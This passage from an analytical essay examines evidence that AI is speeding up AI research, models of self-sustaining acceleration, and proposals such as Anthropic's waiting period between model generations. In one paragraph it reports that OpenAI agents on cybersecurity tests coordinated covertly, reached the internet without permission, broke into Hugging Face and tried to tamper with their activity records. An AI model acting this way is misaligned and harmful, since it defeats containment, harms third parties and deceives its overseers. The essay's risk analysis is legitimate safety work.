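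The estimate has risen with newer models. According to Mowshowitz, it was at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, then 1.7, and then 1.9 with the latest internal models. For the public models alone, a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate would fit the data about as well as a lasting change of pace. The internal models make a lasting change more likely, but outsiders can't test them.

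METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other factors probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. A new training method may be one of them. Epoch AI earlier found faster progress on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

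Readers can't check METR's guess about the role of AI, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

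Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

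### From faster researchers to faster progress

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If software used to provide between half and two thirds of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, software progress has to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.
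2. Software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two have equal weights in a Cobb–Douglas formula and compute for experiments doesn't speed up, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software progress, so between 4 and 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, about 10 might be necessary.

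The factor of 10 means that every researcher thinks, reads and writes ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. It is close to what Anthropic's staff informally told METR's researchers or their own employer, which is that the newest internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Other estimates of the necessary gain are very different, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares several.

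| Estimate | Gain in labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's forecasting model | about 8 times |
| Cotra | about 10 times |
| Anthropic | about 40 times |

Anthropic's figure of 40 comes from its statement that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, which was about fourfold. If 40 is right, a 12-fold gain is far too small to double the pace, and something other than AI labour must explain much of the acceleration. If Redwood Research's figure of 5 is right, the fourfold gain that staff reported in March would already have come close to doubling the pace. The self-reports and METR's index are consistent only if the right figure is near Cotra's.

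Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's numbers imply AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. This forecast relies heavily on METR's report, so it isn't independent evidence that the report is right.

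### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Even a real doubling could be a one-off gain. Suppose a new coding agent makes every researcher four times as productive and later models never improve on that. Under Jones's law, progress speeds up at first, but the faster progress makes ideas harder to find sooner, and the growth rate gradually returns to its old value.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a stricter threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They count acceleration as self-sustaining when AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. Chan and colleagues, citing that paper, judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

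In Jones's law, this threshold has a simple form. Let u be the factor by which AI multiplies research labour, with staff and hardware fixed. Progress accelerates only if u grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

(percentage rise in u) / (percentage rise in A) > β/λ = 1/r

Here A is software efficiency. When AI does all the research, u rises in proportion to A, so the condition is r > 1. Before that point, u can rise faster than A, because each new model also takes over tasks that people used to do. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, u would have to rise at least 1.4-fold with each doubling of A. With their correction for fixed hardware, r is 0.63 and u would have to triple.

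The staff estimates of u rose from 4 to 12 in about seven months, which allows a very rough test of the two conditions. If software efficiency grew threefold a year, it doubled about once in that time, and u rose 3.3-fold per doubling, enough to meet both conditions. If it grew ninefold a year, it doubled nearly twice, and u rose only 1.8-fold per doubling, enough for the first condition but not the second. The two estimates came from different exercises, and either could be far off. The calculation mainly shows that the level of u, which companies report most often, matters less than how quickly u rises as the software improves.

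*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes an AI agent from the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. A fixed mechanism can produce a series of better agents without getting better at producing them. To detect a feedback loop that is getting stronger, researchers would have to test whether each new model produces larger improvements than the previous model did with the same staff and hardware.

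AI companies are starting to publish some of the necessary data. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. This breakdown would help to estimate r. Anthropic's September measurements include how it allocates compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) tracks spending on agents relative to the cost of human labour, how researchers divide their time, and a capability index.

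Companies would also need to publish these series for the same dates, along with the growth of their software efficiency. Even then, rapid hardware growth would make the records hard to interpret. To separate the effect of better AI from that of more chips, a company could give similar teams the same compute budget but different generations of its models, then compare how much each team improves the same training method.

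## Which fears need runaway growth and which do not

AI may have begun to speed up AI research in a feedback loop that never becomes self-sustaining. If so, some fears about AI become much weaker, while others remain as serious as before. As Williams notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), people who predict superintelligence make one claim about the direction of AI and another about how fast and how far it will go. Weak returns in the feedback loop are evidence against the predicted speed, but we can infer little from them about the direction.

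### What each fear assumes

Chan and colleagues tie three risks to an intelligence explosion. The first is that capabilities grow faster than society can adapt. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. The second is that people lose control of AI systems. The third is that checks on power fail, because they work only while no company, state or branch of government can vastly outthink the others.

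These risks depend on acceleration to different degrees, and several other fears don't depend on it at all.

| Fear | What it needs | Is steady progress enough? |
|---|---|---|
| One developer or state gets far ahead within months | Rising growth rates, or a very high constant one | Only if it is very fast |
| Capabilities outrun every institution | Progress much faster than lawmaking, manufacturing and safety research | Only if it is fast |
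| A misaligned AI corrupts its successors | AI that does much of the research with little checking | Yes |
| Misaligned goals cause serious harm | Capable systems, and tests that miss the problem | Yes |
| People misuse AI for cyber or biological attacks | Enough capability, and access to it | Yes |
| People gradually lose control | Delegation that becomes hard to reverse | Yes |

The loop exponent p matters most for the first row. Suppose a rival reaches every level of software three months after the leader, and software starts out improving about threefold a year. The next table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the rival's.

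| Growth | At the start | After 24 months | After 33 months | After 35 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing (p = 0.7) | 1.31 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Exponential (p = 1) | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Accelerating (p = 1.3) | 1.31 | 2.1 | 10 | 102 |
| Exponential, ten times as fast | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

With slowing growth, the same three-month lead shrinks in relative terms. With accelerating growth, a small lead becomes enormous shortly before the date at which the equation reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. The calculation assumes that the rival can't copy the leader. Chan and colleagues say the spread of technology might limit the lead, and cite a finding that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

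Loss of control does not require runaway growth. In July 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 of its agents on cybersecurity tests, each in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This happened without an intelligence explosion and required only capable agents, goals that differed from the developer's, and flawed containment.

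People may gradually lose control of AI even if no agents misbehave. As people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. Slow progress gives institutions more time to notice this, but human skills can keep fading in the meantime. Slower progress helps only if people use the time to maintain their ability to check AI's work.

Acceleration can still make every fear in the table worse. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* warns that a period of faster progress might come just as extremely dangerous capabilities emerge and established alignment techniques stop working. A developer would then have less time to replace those techniques.

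### The case for gradual progress

A sceptic can accept that AI will keep improving and that some systems will have bad goals, but argue that without superlinear returns in the loop, each generation is only a limited advance on the last, so mistakes show up in weaker systems first. The Hugging Face break-in could be an example, since it revealed bad containment while outside investigators could still work out what the agents had done. On this view, rivals also stay close enough to restrain one another, and governments can regulate based on experience instead of guessing. Chan and colleagues accept parts of this case, agreeing that AI may become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, and that it could speed up safety research.

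Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* provides the philosophical version. Its target is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that such a claim needs unusually strong evidence, because few processes sustain accelerating growth for long. He then gives four reasons to expect that this one would not:

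- Good ideas get harder to find.
- One slow part of a process can hold up the rest.
- Physical limits and the supply of resources constrain hardware.
- Intelligence seems to grow less than in proportion to the inputs.

Thorstad also finds the arguments in favor too weak. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a fairly small difference in ability led to a large difference in what they could design. Thorstad replies that this comparison covers a narrow range of human intelligence, while the hypothesis requires the pattern to hold over many orders of magnitude. Ord's warning about measured exponents supports this reply, since returns over a short stretch don't determine later returns.

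The four reasons are less decisive. Ideas have become harder to find in chip research too, yet returns there were far above the threshold for acceleration. A loop can speed up even if hardware gives sublinear returns in performance, and whether those returns look sublinear depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Physical limits will eventually end growth, but a loop could raise performance a great deal before reaching them. The point about bottlenecks remains the strongest, because nobody has yet shown whether AI research can accelerate on fixed hardware.

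The singularity hypothesis, which Thorstad argues against, is a much stronger claim than most of the fears in the table require. An AI only slightly better than the best human hackers could do great damage if many copies of it ran at once. Refuting the hypothesis would remove one argument for expecting catastrophe, but the risks from misuse and misaligned goals would remain.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a different case for gradual change. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects on society more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*,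 a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects.

Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform, and they call resilience, the ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defence. They criticise both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle.

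Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that current AI is close to running the loop. Most tests of automated research use tasks with easily checked results, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR similarly found that models were poor at designing evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test as models improve, and a result from 2026 is weak evidence of how long the gap will last.

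Bottlenecks in adopting AI protect against some dangers better than others. A hospital needs approval, training and new procedures before it can use a new system, but a software company can use a new model in its own research within days. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for anyone to adopt them. Attackers also face fewer procedures than defenders. Chan and colleagues note that even in cybersecurity, where defences could in principle move as fast as attacks, slow organisations could hold defenders back. Slow institutions may therefore add to the danger of misuse.

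### Fast change without runaway growth

The opposing case doesn't depend on superlinear returns either. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year. The European Union's AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to entry into force. At ten times the pace, more than 30 years' worth of AI progress would occur in that time. In the table of leads, the same speed-up increases a three-month lead from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 16.

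Growth can be called "gradual" because the growth rate isn't rising, or because people have time to respond. The sceptic's argument establishes only the first, but the conclusions about correcting errors require the second.

Growth in computing power historically added about 71 Elo points a year to the strength of Go programs. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion. DeepMind later rated that version at 3,144 Elo. It rated a version from about 15 months later, which won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, at 4,858. At the historical pace, that 1,714-point gain would have taken about 24 years.

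Most of the gain came from better training and software, since the later version played on far less hardware. The ratings are based partly on games between programs, so they may exaggerate the gap as measured against human players. Still, Go programs went from losing to professionals to beating the world's best player in less than two years. People designed every version, so this happened without a feedback loop. Chess programs, with similar returns to computing power, took decades to go from club level to world champion. Logarithmic returns therefore do not determine how long AI stays at a level where people can still compete with it.

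Growing investment can also offset diminishing returns. Even with logarithmic returns, capability rises steadily as long as compute grows exponentially. Compute can't grow that way for long, because ten years of fourfold annual growth would multiply it a million times. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown soon, because larger projects take longer to complete and investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will want to see returns before funding each further increase.

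*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns (2025)* calculates the effect of slower compute growth in a simple model where new algorithms depend on compute for experiments. If compute growth halves, the growth rate of time horizons halves too. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months, and yearly growth would fall from tenfold to about threefold. But the model assumes, as the sceptics do, that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. If that assumption is wrong, a slowdown in investment would slow AI progress much less.

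### A wait between generations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities should advance more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

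The speed limit would bar a developer from using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei has said it could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

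A waiting period lengthens the time between turns without changing the gain from each one, more like the delayed neutrons that slowed the growth in Fermi's reactor than the control rod Amodei compares it to. Control rods absorb neutrons, so that each neutron leads to fewer new ones.

During the wait, research continues with the previous model. The speed of improvement then depends on the level that AI had reached some time T earlier. If AI does all the research and growth would otherwise be exponential, the equation becomes:

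dA/dt = kA(t−T)

Growth is still exponential, but at a lower rate g, which satisfies ge^(gT) = k. The table shows how many times better software becomes in a year.

| Wait | At a threefold pace | At ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 59,000 |
| 14 days | 2.9 | 3,200 |
| 60 days | 2.6 | 135 |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 57 |

A 60-day wait hardly slows growth when the loop runs at three times the pace, but it slows growth sharply when the loop runs much faster. It would also narrow the gap between developers who observed it. At ten times the pace, a three-month lead would give a developer an advantage of about 3.4 times instead of 16.

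More detailed forecasts suggest the total delay would be short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which favors a longer delay. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might give an extra year or two.

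A developer could try to avoid a rule that delays internal deployment of better models by making many small improvements, none of them "significantly" better than the last. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang suggests comparing each version with the last model to complete its wait. The proposal would let developers keep training a model while it waited. If they had to stop training too, they would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and untried algorithms would pile up in the meantime.

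Any fixed wait that developers could not avoid would set a minimum generation time and so rule out singular growth. Ord already considers such a minimum very likely, so the greater benefit is that testers would have time to find a misaligned model before it helps build its successors.

The value of this time depends on the tests. If they miss a model's bad goals, the developer will start using the model for research on day 61. annawang expects more capable models to have problems that take longer to appear, such as those that occur only in large groups of agents or on long tasks. The wait would not by itself prevent criminals from misusing a released model, or companies from handing over more decisions to AI. It also would not apply to a developer in a country without the rule.

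Some critics think the proposal falls far short. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14 days to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, in which case 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks.

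A wait also leaves developers free to make each step as large as they can. Chan and colleagues therefore list a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and Ord mentions a monthly limit. Regulators would need a measure of capability that developers could not easily game, and would have to apply it evenly. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.
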